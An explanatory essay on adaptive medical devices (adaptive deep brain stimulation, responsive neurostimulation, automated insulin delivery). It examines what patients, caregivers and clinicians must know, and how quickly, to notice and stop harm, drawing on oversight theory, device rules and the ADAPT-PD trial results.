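# Can clinicians and patients know enough about an adaptive medical device to prevent harm?

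## What is an adaptive medical device, and who oversees it?

An adaptive medical device measures some state of the body and changes its own treatment in response, without a person approving each change. Engineers call this a closed loop. Examples include insulin pumps that follow a glucose sensor and brain implants that adjust their electrical stimulation in response to a recorded brain signal. Treatment continues at night, at work and on holiday, with no clinician present. Safety still depends partly on patients, relatives and clinicians noticing when the treatment goes wrong and stepping in. They can do that only if they know enough about the device early enough.

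### Open and closed loops

Many treatments run in an open loop, meaning that a clinician chooses a dose or setting and it stays the same until somebody changes it. One example is conventional deep brain stimulation (DBS), which delivers electrical pulses through electrodes deep in the brain. The American Parkinson Disease Association (APDA) explains in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* that clinicians set the stimulation by hand at appointments, based on the symptoms they see and what the patient reports. The brain's needs change through the day with activity, emotional state and the timing of medication, so a setting that suits a patient in the morning may be too weak or too strong by the afternoon.

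A closed loop adds a sensor and a rule. The sensor takes a measurement, the rule turns the measurement into a new setting, the device delivers treatment at that setting, and the sensor measures again. When engineers write that a device "decides", they mean that it calculates the new setting. The next measurement partly reflects the body's response to the last change, much as a thermostat measures the temperature of a room that its own boiler has been heating. Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025) describe the same cycle in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, a review of 66 clinical studies, and note that "adaptive" and "responsive" are other terms for "closed-loop".

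A clinician can tell what treatment an open-loop device delivers from the settings in the patient's chart, apart from any adjustment the patient has made. For a closed-loop device, the chart contains a rule for setting the treatment and the limits on that rule, but the treatment at any given moment also depends on what the sensor detected.

In *From Neural Sensing to Stimulation*, Ruiz-Mateos Serrano, Troughton and colleagues (2025) describe closed-loop devices such as pacemakers and insulin pumps as standard in their specialties, but adaptive devices for the nervous system as still at an early stage. The neural devices closest to widespread use were all developed from open-loop treatments. According to the paper, they are mainly meant to match existing care while causing fewer side effects or requiring fewer operations to replace the battery.

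### Three devices

**Adaptive DBS** treats Parkinson's disease, a progressive disorder that causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement. The standard drug, levodopa, can wear off between doses, and about 40% of patients develop involuntary movements (dyskinesias) after four to six years of taking it, according to the *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices. The adaptive system covered in the summary runs on Medtronic's Percept stimulator. Its electrodes both stimulate the brain and record the local field potential, the combined electrical rhythm of nearby nerve cells, between 8 and 30 cycles per second. Strong activity between 13 and 30 cycles per second is associated with stiffness and slowness, according to the APDA.

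The device adjusts its current in one of two modes. In the first, the current rises while the signal is above a single threshold and falls while the signal is below it. In the second, there are two thresholds, and the current holds steady while the signal is between them. Depending on the device's programming, a change in current can take from a quarter of a second to 30 minutes, and in the two-threshold mode the signal may have to stay past a threshold for up to six minutes before the current starts to change. In both modes, a clinician must set upper and lower limits for the current that are safe for that patient.

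Medtronic has sold the adaptive feature in Japan since May 2020. On January 13, 2025, Medtronic (2025) announced that it had obtained the CE mark for the feature, covering the European Union and the United Kingdom. The FDA approved it on February 20, 2025, for people with Parkinson's disease who respond to levodopa but whose medication no longer controls their symptoms well enough. Medtronic had built the feature into the Percept and left it disabled, so clinicians could turn it on through a software update in people who already had the implant. In its announcement of the American approval, Medtronic (2025) said that more than 40,000 patients worldwide had been treated with Percept devices, though fewer use the adaptive mode.

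**Responsive neurostimulation (RNS)** treats epilepsy that drugs have failed to control. The RNS System, made by NeuroPace, sits in an opening in the skull beneath the scalp and connects to one or two leads that surgeons place in or near the spots where seizures begin. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), the implant monitors the brain's electrical activity with detectors that a physician tunes for each patient. When the activity meets the detectors' criteria, the implant delivers short trains of pulses meant to break up the pattern before the patient has a seizure. How often it stimulates depends on the patient's brain and the physician's settings, not on a schedule. The SSED also states that the system "is not a seizure detection device", so a burst of stimulation in its records shows that brain activity met the criteria, but not necessarily that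 a seizure was on its way.

The FDA approved the system on November 14, 2013, for adults with partial-onset seizures, which start in a limited part of the brain. Doctors must have traced the seizures to no more than two sites, and at least two drugs must have failed. NeuroPace has since applied to extend the approval to idiopathic generalized epilepsy, in which seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start. On July 28, 2026, the company disclosed that the FDA considered the application not approvable in its current form and wanted more clinical evidence (NeuroPace, 2026). It was still preparing to meet with the agency when it published its second-quarter results (NeuroPace, 2026).

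**Automated insulin delivery** treats type 1 diabetes, in which the pancreas makes no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An algorithm uses readings from a glucose sensor under the skin to set the dose delivered by a pump worn on the body. The first such device approved in the United States was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. According to the FDA, it measures glucose every five minutes and gives or withholds insulin accordingly. It automates only the background insulin that the body needs around the clock. Users still have to request a dose when they eat, so the maker calls the system a "hybrid" closed loop.

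Medtronic (2016) announced that approval on September 28, 2016. The approval covered people aged 14 and over and was based on a trial in which 123 participants used the closed loop for three months without a serious adverse event. The FDA still ordered another study of how the device performed in everyday use, and warned that this version was unsafe for children aged six or younger and anyone who needs less than eight units of insulin a day. The technology has since become much more familiar, and Haag and colleagues describe closed-loop insulin delivery as transforming diabetes management.

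### Who can step in

Haag and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of closed-loop neurotechnology. Of these, 43 documented side effects linked to the closed-loop systems, and eight reported that surgeons or patients had the system removed. Several people can act before a system is removed, though their powers differ considerably.

The patient is always with the device but has the fewest controls. A person with adaptive DBS carries a handset that can adjust stimulation within limits the clinician has set and can pause the adaptive mode. The FDA notes that pausing differs from switching off, because stimulation then goes to a fixed level that the clinician programmed beforehand. A person with RNS has a magnet that suppresses stimulation for as long as it is held over the implant. If the physician has enabled the function, the magnet also makes the implant save a recording of the brain's activity.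 The magnet cannot change the detectors' sensitivity.

People who use automated insulin delivery are more involved. They request doses at meals, and their glucose sensors typically give them current readings, trend arrows and alarms. Bemporad, De Domenico and Pozzilli (2026), in *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care*, remark that people with diabetes use such tools every day, while other patients might encounter them only in isolated clinical visits. The pump is also outside the body, so its user can take it off. But a person with type 1 diabetes who does so has no insulin supply until they inject some, so stopping the device is a medical decision with its own risks.

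Adaptive DBS removes some of this daily contact. Medtronic says the feature minimizes the need for patients to adjust stimulation by hand, and that is a relief for someone whose symptoms swing several times a day. But it also gives the patient fewer occasions to compare how they feel with what the stimulator is doing.

Relatives and other caregivers have a formal role, because the FDA's summaries rule out both brain implants for people who cannot operate the patient equipment and have nobody to help them. A spouse can press pause, hold the magnet in place or run the RNS home monitor, and may see the patient every day.

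Clinicians have the most control over an individual's treatment but much less frequent contact. With adaptive DBS, they choose the sensing band, the thresholds, the limits on the current and how fast it changes. With RNS, they use a laptop and a wand that communicates with the implant to watch brain activity live, retrieve stored data and load new detection or stimulation settings. Most of this happens at appointments. The RNS home monitor helps somewhat between appointments, because a patient or caregiver can use it to send data to a database that the clinician consults (in the version the FDA approved in 2013, over an analog telephone line), but new settings still come from the clinician's own programmer. For DBS, the APDA still describes remote monitoring and remote fine-tuning as future possibilities. A sensor that reads glucose every five minutes takes 288 readings a day, so if appointments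 are three months apart, the algorithm will process nearly 26,000 readings between them.

The manufacturer writes the algorithm, chooses the default settings and determines which of them a clinician may change. It can also change what every device of a given model can do, as Medtronic did when it activated a feature that had been dormant for years in devices implanted in people's chests. But the manufacturer focuses on the product and can seldom see that a particular patient is having a bad week. Regulators are even further removed from individual patients. The FDA decides what may be sold and for whom, and can require studies after approval, as it did for the 670G.

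### Opacity, learned rules and explanations

A device is opaque to a person who cannot find out, or cannot understand, why it acted as it did. Bemporad and colleagues use the common term "black box" for artificial intelligence systems whose decision process is hidden from the people who rely on them. Devices without artificial intelligence can also be opaque. The threshold rule in adaptive DBS is simple, but it is opaque to a patient who has never been told what the threshold is or what the signal's level was an hour ago. Opacity also depends on the person. The clinician who programmed the device may understand behavior that puzzles the patient, and an engineer at the manufacturer may understand behavior that puzzles the clinician.

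A learned rule is a decision rule whose parameters come from fitting a model to data by machine learning, whereas a conventional rule has parameters that somebody wrote down. A neurologist who sets a threshold can usually give a reason for the number, but a learned rule may contain a great many numbers that are there only because they made the model fit its examples. NeuroPace's ECoG Assistant, which helps clinicians review the recordings stored by an RNS implant, uses a learned rule. According to PharmaShots' *NeuroPace Receives the US FDA Approval for ECoG Assistant*, the company developed it from 124,450 brain recordings that epilepsy specialists had labeled, and it picks out the recordings that merit a closer look. It does not control the stimulation. This is typical for now, at least in the brain. Ruiz-Mateos Serrano and colleagues report that the more advanced control methods, including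 reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its rule by trial and error, still rarely run in real time in human patients because they require so much computation.

Here, an explanation is an account a person can read of why a device or model produced a particular output. Bemporad and colleagues similarly define explainability as users' ability to understand the rationale behind outputs. An explanation method is a technique for generating such accounts, which can be readable and still misdescribe the computation.

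### The off switch

Patients can interrupt all three devices in some way, but they may not know when to do so. For example, if someone with adaptive DBS turns stiff one afternoon, the cause may be a dose of levodopa wearing off, the disease getting worse, or a badly chosen threshold that has kept the current too low. Pressing the pause button addresses the cause only in the last case, and only if the fixed level that takes over is higher than the current the stimulator was already delivering.

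With RNS, the cause may lie outside the body. According to the FDA summary, tests before approval showed that nearby radio-frequency identification equipment, used in many access cards and stock tags, could disturb the implant's recording and so might set off stimulation. The FDA accepted that any such stimulation would be within a safe range, at the strength the physician had programmed, and the label carries a precaution about it. A patient near a tag reader may well be carrying the magnet, but to use it they would need to know that the reader was there, that it could trigger the implant, and that it was doing so at that moment.

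## What must a person know to prevent a harm?

Most research on the gap between being able to stop a device and knowing when to stop it concerns AI systems and autonomous weapons. Its definitions do not depend on machine learning, so they also apply to a stimulator that follows a simple threshold.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

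- Causal power: the person is able to change the relevant part of the world, which may be the system itself or what follows from its actions.
- Epistemic access: the person has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", including the risk and an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any course of action open to them and then carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person's intentions suit the role, so an overseer wants to reduce risks while giving due weight to other people's interests.

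Someone whose pump has delivered too much insulin can eat sugar. This counts as causal power, even though it doesn't affect the pump, because it changes what the insulin does to them. Sterz and colleagues exclude from causal power any "pseudo-options" that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. When a patient's handset has already reached the clinician's upper limit, the button for more current is a pseudo-option because pressing it has no effect.

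A person can have causal power but lack epistemic access. Suppose that a man with adaptive DBS becomes irritable and reckless with money over a month. His wife knows where the handset is and how to pause the adaptive mode. But his tremor is better than it has been for years, so it does not occur to her that the stimulator could be involved, and she does not pause it. *Correcting the Brain?*, a paper on neurotechnology and AI, treats stimulation for Parkinson's disease as fairly unproblematic and notes that users can often alter it or switch it off. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, that ability establishes only causal power, which is one of four conditions.

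The remaining conditions can fail separately. A person having a seizure may have a magnet within reach and know what it is for, yet be unable to pick it up. Low blood sugar can impair a person's thinking just when they need to act. A patient may also lack the intention to prevent harm, for example because they enjoy the elation that a high setting brings and decide not to mention it at the next appointment.

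Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about some things, provided that they know enough to reduce the risk, and the paper leaves open how much is enough in a given setting. (Causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make a person morally responsible, on this account, which bears on who is to blame when oversight fails.)

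Epistemic control is the part of control over a device that depends on knowledge. A person has it when they know enough, early enough, to use their causal power well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides oversight into monitoring, which supplies the knowledge, and intervention, which uses the causal power. Monitoring succeeds only if the information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. In one of the paper's worked examples, automated insulin delivery, the glucose level is available on the display, but a sleeping user may miss the alarm. A user who is awake may mistake a "compression low", a false low reading caused by pressure on the sensor, for a real one and eat sugar they do not need.

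### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which is mainly about autonomous weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the presence of a human operator does not guarantee control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop", but may have too little information, or too few options, to control what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

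Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. A stimulator that follows a brain rhythm can make the same kind of error whenever the rhythm and the symptom do not change together.

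*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, a paper on the ethics of neural prostheses, describes an imaginary patient, based loosely on a real one, whose closed-loop DBS treats depression. At a close friend's funeral, she realizes that she is not really sad and that she has said something inappropriate. The device has detected what looks like worsening depression and counteracted it. Tracking fails because the stimulation does not respond to her good reason to grieve, even though the device may be working exactly as its designers intended.

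Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could happen with an implant if the neurologist felt responsible for the patient but didn't know, as the manufacturer's engineers did, that certain movements disturbed the recording.

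Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, apply the theory to medicine and argue that patients, as well as clinicians, should be among the people in control. On this view, control depends partly on whose concerns are taken seriously. A patient who says she no longer feels like herself is giving a reason to change the treatment, but if her clinician dismisses it, the settings will stay the same.

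The two accounts agree that the ability to intervene is not enough, and both draw on work on moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Sterz and colleagues ask whether a particular overseer can reduce the risk in a particular situation, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess a whole arrangement of people and machines, including its design history. In their account, the person who understands the device may therefore be an engineer who has never met the patient. Their account also doesn't require good intentions, so a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful control of it. Sterz and colleagues would count an overseer with bad intentions as ineffective. Their four conditions also include no counterpart to tracking, which is a requirement on how the device behaves.

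An engineer's understanding of the device may satisfy tracing without helping a patient who is in trouble at three in the morning. It can help beforehand, by shaping the limits within which the device acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) call this anticipatory oversight in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They discuss AI agents that take many small actions, where reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Their example is a software secretary that has a good reason for each meeting it declines, although over a week most of the people it turns away are students seeking supervision. They propose that people set the agent's rules, its limits and the conditions for calling in a human in advance, and revise them after inspecting what the agent did.

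Reviewing every action is hard even when the actions are few. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants often checked every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. An insulin algorithm that adjusts the dose day and night is even harder to check this way. A neurologist who sets upper and lower limits on a stimulator's current practices a form of anticipatory oversight. The neurologist must also know how the patient responds at each end of the range, but can learn this in the clinic before anything goes wrong.

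### Four things to know

*From trade-offs to translation*, a 2026 roadmap for neurotechnology, argues that people with adaptive devices and their clinicians need to understand what the devices are doing, check it and step in throughout treatment. To prevent a harm, a person needs to know four things: that something is wrong, that the device is the cause, which action would help, and what effects that action will have. Only some of these depend on knowing the device's internal reasons, meaning the signal values, thresholds and calculations that produced a particular change in treatment.

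A person can usually notice that something is wrong without knowing how the device works. They might feel shaky, see a low glucose reading or hear from a spouse that they have become short-tempered. But they need something to compare these signs with, such as a target range or a memory of how they used to be. Automation can make problems harder to notice, and Gaube and colleagues list reduced vigilance and masked symptoms among the ways automated insulin delivery can fail.

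To attribute the problem to the device, a person needs a record of what the device did and when, but usually not an account of why. If the current rose on Tuesday and slurred speech began on Tuesday, the timing is a good reason to suspect the device, whatever made the current rise. Mood changes are harder to attribute, because a patient may naturally take them for a change in their own outlook rather than a symptom. One scientist quoted in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* imagined a patient saying, "A tremor doesn't represent me. It's a dysfunction." The scientist thought mood and energy were much closer to a person's core sense of being.

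Adaptive devices make the cause of a symptom harder to identify because their output follows the body. Treatment and symptoms can rise and fall together even when the device is working perfectly. If a log shows high current during every bout of stiffness, the device could be causing the stiffness or responding to it. A clinician who can see the signal and threshold the device uses may discover, for instance, that the current rose because a movement had disturbed the recording. Alternatively, the clinician can hold the current at a fixed level for a while and see whether the stiffness changes. This test can work even if nobody understands how the device adjusts the current.

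A person can get relief by eating sugar, pausing the adaptive mode or holding a magnet over an implant, without knowing why the device acted as it did. Preventing the same problem next week often requires some of that knowledge. A neurologist who knows that the current stayed low because the signal never reached the threshold can lower the threshold. With a learned rule, there may be no single number to change, and a clinician who does not know what the rule responds to will struggle to predict where it will go wrong next. The clinician can still return to fixed settings, or ask the manufacturer for a different rule and test it.

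Closed loops make the biggest difference to the last piece of knowledge, what the action itself will do. Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues (2020), in *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*, explain how a sensible-looking correction can cause harm. When glucose is high, the algorithm increases the insulin, but insulin under the skin takes time to act. A user who sees no quick improvement and adds a manual dose is likely to end up with low glucose (hypoglycemia). Taking a mealtime dose late carries a similar risk, because the algorithm may already have responded to the meal and the pump's dose calculator may not count that insulin. Boughton and colleagues encourage users to check what the system has delivered before making a correction.

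An adaptive device can also change how much carbohydrate a person needs to treat low glucose. Guidelines have recommended 15 to 20 grams, but a device that predicts a low may already have suspended insulin for some time, so less may be needed. In *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, Pinsker, Bartee and colleagues (2021) observed ten adults for 20 hours on an experimental system that does this. The median rescue was 9 grams, and nobody needed a second one. The study was tiny, but Italian pediatric specialists also recommend a smaller dose for children whose closed loop is in automated mode, in *Recommendations for recognizing, risk stratifying, treating, and managing children and adolescents*. They advise 0.1 grams of glucose per kilogram of body weight for these children instead of the general 0.3, which is 3 grams instead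 of 9 for a 30-kilogram child. Some systems also don't let users enter the sugar they have eaten, which raises the risk of overcorrection and a rebound to high glucose, according to *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement.

None of this requires the user to know why the algorithm chose a particular dose. "Check what it has delivered" and "take less sugar than you used to" are rules of thumb that a nurse can teach. Boughton and colleagues want users to understand how their system works, but by this they mean knowing its inputs, its adjustable settings and when to leave automated mode. In their study of newly diagnosed adolescents, some technically competent users interacted with the system in ways that could worsen their glucose control, while others whom professionals had expected to struggle did well because they let it run. This is a clinical impression,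 not a measured comparison, but it suggests that users also need to know when not to intervene.

### Is there enough time?

All of this knowledge has to arrive before the harm does. Gaube and colleagues note that a delay between a warning sign and a failure limits what an overseer can do. The condition for prevention can take the form of an inequality:

time to notice + time to attribute + time to reach someone able to act + time for the action to take effect < time from fault to harm

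The table applies it to a sudden insulin overdose and to a slow change of mood. The figures are illustrative, not measurements of how long people take.

| Illustrative case | Notice | Attribute | Reach someone | Take effect | Total | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose: alarm wakes the user, who eats sugar | 40 min | 0 min | 5 min | 15 min | 60 min | 90 min |
| Overdose: alarm wakes the user, who only suspends the pump | 40 min | 5 min | 0 min | 75 min | 120 min | 90 min |
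| Overdose: false sensor reading, no alarm, partner sees symptoms | 80 min | 0 min | 5 min | 15 min | 100 min | 90 min |
| Mood: routine follow-up | 28 days | 21 days | 21 days | 7 days | 77 days | 56 days |
| Mood: appointment within two days | 28 days | 21 days | 2 days | 7 days | 58 days | 56 days |
| Mood: device log points to the stimulator | 28 days | 3 days | 21 days | 7 days | 59 days | 56 days |
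| Mood: quick appointment and useful log | 28 days | 3 days | 2 days | 7 days | 40 days | 56 days |

The 90 minutes comes from a real case that did not involve an adaptive device. *Dissecting the causal link between transient hypoglycemic coma and gut-brain axis imbalance* (Liu, Liu and Lou, 2026) reports that a malfunctioning insulin pen gave a man 40 units instead of 4. Ninety minutes later he was unresponsive. Intravenous glucose brought his blood sugar back to normal within 15 minutes. The interval varies. In a series of insulin poisonings, reported in *Proceedings of Réanimation 2017* (Habacha, Chatbri and colleagues, 2017), symptoms from rapid-acting insulin took from 15 minutes to two hours to begin.

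A user with low glucose can eat sugar before working out the cause, because sugar is needed whatever the cause. After a very large insulin overdose, the user would also need medical help. The cause still matters afterwards, since a faulty pump may go on delivering too much insulin. Suspending the pump is not enough to treat the low glucose, even when the user has correctly identified the pump as the cause. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a British guideline, warns against treating hypoglycemia by suspending the pump alone because it does not work quickly enough. Suspension stops further insulin, but the insulin already under the skin goes on working.

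A false sensor reading is worse, because the same reading can determine both the dose and the alarm. If the sensor reports high glucose when the true level is falling, the algorithm adds insulin and the low-glucose alarm does not sound. The user then depends on symptoms, a finger-prick test or another person to detect the fall.

For the mood change, suppose a clinician adjusts a stimulator and eight weeks (56 days) later the patient does something hard to undo, such as leaving a job. A faster appointment and a better record together bring the total down to 40 days, but neither saves enough time by itself. If the patient can pause the adaptive mode at home and see what happens, the pause can serve as both a test and a temporary remedy, with no wait for an appointment. Routine review alone could easily come too late. Gaube and colleagues put routine clinical reviews of automated insulin delivery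 at once a quarter, an interval longer than 56 days.

The inequality is a simplification. Steps can overlap, as when a patient phones the clinic while still unsure of the cause. Harm often builds gradually, so even late action may prevent some of it. Nobody knows the time to harm in advance, which is a reason to want a wide margin.

### Does ordinary medicine meet this standard?

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and their patients usually know less. One might object that if preventing harm requires more knowledge than this, much of ordinary medicine fails to meet that standard, and it seems unfair to hold devices to it.

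A person can meet the standard without understanding the mechanism. A doctor who is unsure how an antidepressant works still knows much of what they need to know: the dose, the common side effects, roughly when to expect them and how to stop the drug safely. The knowledge can also be divided among several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and who is responsible for checking, or having others check, that the cockpit will let the pilot do what they ought to do. Designers should make that checking feasible. Patients can rely on clinicians and manufacturers in the same way, as long as whoever has the relevant knowledge can supply it in time.

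The objection is still partly right. A slow change of mood can be hard to attribute to a tablet too, and some drug side effects surely do damage before anybody makes the connection. This does not mean doctors should withdraw those drugs, since trials and dose limits also protect patients. Whether a treatment can be safe without anyone understanding it is a separate question. But where the people involved could not notice a harm, attribute it to the treatment and act in time, nobody should count their vigilance as a safeguard against it.

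The standard may also be too weak. Sterz and colleagues count knowledge as sufficient when it is enough to achieve the overseer's objectives, and the overseer may discover only after a failure that it was not enough. Breaking the knowledge into parts and estimating the delays makes the condition easier to check beforehand. Before turning on an adaptive mode, a clinic can ask who would notice if the patient's mood changed, what record that person could consult, and how soon somebody could change the settings.

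## How does the device decide, and what makes its decisions opaque?

The rule that controls commercial adaptive DBS is short enough to work through by hand, and its developers have published it. But a clinician cannot predict from the rule alone what current a patient will receive at a given time, because that also depends on the settings, the patient's brain signal and, in one of the two modes, what the current was a few minutes earlier.

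### From brain signal to current

*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Medtronic tested in ADAPT-PD, the trial that supported its American approval. The implant samples the local field potential 250 times a second and calculates the power (roughly, the strength) of the signal in a band 5 hertz (cycles per second) wide. The clinician centers this band on the patient's strongest rhythm between 8 and 30 hertz. This peak is usually in the beta band, the range from 13 to 30 hertz associated with stiffness and slowness. Beta power tends to rise as levodopa wears off and to fall when levodopa or stimulation takes effect. Clinicians found a usable peak in 84% of the trial's 68 main participants.

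The implant compares the power with one or two thresholds. If the power stays past a threshold for a set time, called the onset time, the current starts to change gradually, which is called the ramp.

The single-threshold mode reacts to short bursts of beta activity. Researchers have linked bursts longer than half a second with low medication and worse symptoms. The implant updates its measurement every 100 milliseconds. Once the power has stayed above the threshold for the onset time (200 to 500 milliseconds in the trial), the current climbs to its upper limit in 250 milliseconds. It drops to the lower limit just as fast when the power goes below the threshold. With an onset time of 300 milliseconds, full current arrives a little over half a second after a burst begins. Bursts shorter than the onset time get no response. After each change, the implant ignores the signal for 550 milliseconds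 by default, to avoid treating the change in stimulation as brain activity. When the power crosses the threshold on one side of the brain, the current changes on both sides.

The dual-threshold mode holds the current steady while the power is between the thresholds, and it follows the slower rise and fall of medication. In the trial, the onset time was 1.2 to 2 seconds, and by default the current took 2.5 minutes to ramp up and 5 minutes to ramp down.

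Clinicians in the trial first set the limits on the current. With the patient off medication, they looked for the highest current that controlled symptoms without troublesome side effects. With the patient on medication, they looked for the lowest current that still controlled symptoms. For the dual-threshold mode, they then took the patient off medication again and averaged beta power over 30 seconds at each limit. The average at the lower current became the upper threshold, and the average at the higher current became the lower threshold.

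For the single-threshold mode, they measured the power with no stimulation and again at the upper limit. By default they put the threshold three-quarters of the way from the first value to the second. If the averages were 1,000 and 400 units, for instance, the threshold would be 1,000 − 0.75 × (1,000 − 400) = 550 units.

The lower limit on the current is meant to prevent undertreatment. Earlier experiments let the current fall to zero, and in at least one of them patients' symptoms sometimes came back.

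### A dual-threshold example

Suppose a patient has thresholds of 250 and 500 units and current limits of 2.2 and 2.7 milliamps. These values are similar to some used in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025). If the current takes 2.5 minutes to rise through the full range of 0.5 milliamps and 5 minutes to fall back, it rises by 0.2 milliamps a minute and falls by 0.1. The current starts at 2.4 milliamps. The table leaves out the onset time, which is only a second or two.

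| Minutes | Beta power (units) | What the rule does | Current at the end (mA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 600 | Raises the current | 2.6 |
| 1 to 4 | 400 | Holds it | 2.6 |
| 4 to 8 | 200 | Lowers it | 2.2 |
| 8 to 12 | 400 | Holds it | 2.2 |

The signal is at 400 units at two different times, but the current is 2.6 milliamps the first time and 2.2 the second. Between the thresholds, the current depends on its level when the signal entered that range. Engineers call this hysteresis. Someone who knows the rule, the settings and the present signal cannot work out the current without the recent history.

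The drop to 200 units could have several causes. If the patient's levodopa has started to work, she needs less current, and the rule is doing what its designers intended. But beta power also falls during sleep, and it usually falls during voluntary movement. When clinicians in the trial tested the settings, they had participants flex their wrists repeatedly to make the signal change. A patient who is still stiff and gets up to clear the table may therefore have a low reading for a few minutes, because movement masks the signal of her stiffness. The rule lowers the current by 0.1 milliamps a minute in all these cases, because its only input, beta power, is the same.

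The error can continue after its cause has ended, because when she sits down or wakes up, the current stays at 2.2 milliamps until the signal goes above 500. After setup, Busch and colleagues encountered problems that included long periods of poor symptom control in the morning, and they recommend lowering the upper threshold if the current does not recover after sleep. The clinician chose 2.2 milliamps as the lowest effective current, so in principle it should still be enough. But in four of their eight patients, a lower limit chosen while the patient was on medication turned out to be too low.

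### The ADAPT-PD trial

ADAPT-PD tested both modes in people's homes. Ten centers in the United States, Canada and Europe enrolled 85 people who already had stable DBS at fixed settings. The main group had 68 people, and the other 17 used electrodes that steer the current in a chosen direction. Participants spent a month on their usual stimulation, then up to two months having clinicians adjust the adaptive settings. Those who accepted both modes then used each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which. Those who accepted only one mode tested that one. They could then continue with the mode they preferred for about ten more months.

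Participants kept diaries of their "on" time, when medication and stimulation controlled their symptoms, and noted any troublesome dyskinesia. A participant counted as a success if their good "on" time fell by less than two hours a day with adaptive stimulation compared with fixed stimulation. The trial's target was success in at least half the participants. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports success rates of 91% for the dual-threshold mode and 79% for the single-threshold mode.

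This endpoint shows whether adaptive stimulation is roughly as good as fixed stimulation, so a person could meet it while getting somewhat worse. According to the FDA, good "on" time rose by an average of 1.3 hours a day with two thresholds and 0.6 hours with one, but individual results varied widely. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), reports that 22 participants did better with the dual-threshold mode than with fixed stimulation and 13 did worse. With the single-threshold mode, 13 did better and 16 did worse.

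The success rates are also less certain than they look. The original endpoint allowed a loss of up to one standard deviation, which the FDA said could inflate the chance of a false positive. The two-hour limit was stricter, but it was set after the fact, which ruled out a formal statistical test. The analysis also left out people who had tried a mode during setup and found it unacceptable. With them included, the success rates in the FDA's summary are 79% for two thresholds and 64% for one, and the lower confidence bound for the single-threshold mode is 46%, below the trial's target. Participants knew when they had moved from fixed to adaptive stimulation, which could have affected their diary entries. Medtronic acknowledges in its overview of the trial, *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, that it cannot conclude that adaptive stimulation is superior.

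Side effects were most common during setup. Of the 70 people who entered that phase, 39 had side effects related to stimulation, most often dyskinesia or worsening Parkinson's symptoms, and 25 temporarily paused the adaptive mode. Stimulation-related side effects occurred in 17 of 60 people in the evaluation phase and 17 of 59 in the much longer follow-up. Within the main group, Medtronic counted them in 8 of 35 people using one threshold and 5 of 40 using two. No serious device-related event occurred through the ten-month follow-up, but one participant had two such events in the optional period after it, a fall and a spinal fracture. No group stayed on fixed stimulation over the same months, as Koeglsperger and colleagues note, so it is hard to tell how many of the side effects would have happened anyway.

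### Artifacts and maladaptation

Busch and colleagues, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, used the commercial dual-threshold mode in eight patients who still had symptoms on fixed stimulation. Each patient needed between 4 and 13 programming visits. One dropped out because the visits were too burdensome for the expected benefit. The other seven rated their well-being at home, and the average rose from 5.9 to 6.7 points. Six of them kept the adaptive mode, while the seventh returned to fixed stimulation because of persistent trouble walking. The group was tiny and the patients knew which treatment they were getting, so the paper is weak evidence of benefit and more informative about what can go wrong.

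At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres. The rule was running correctly, but these patients were in effect receiving open-loop stimulation there. In one hemisphere, the beta power hardly ever fell below the lower threshold, so the current stayed high for most of the day until the team raised the thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500. Another patient's thresholds, which came from recordings made in the clinic, were too high for daily life, so the current stayed at its lower limit while the patient still had symptoms. In three hemispheres, the signal drifted over several days, so the thresholds had to be adjusted repeatedly.

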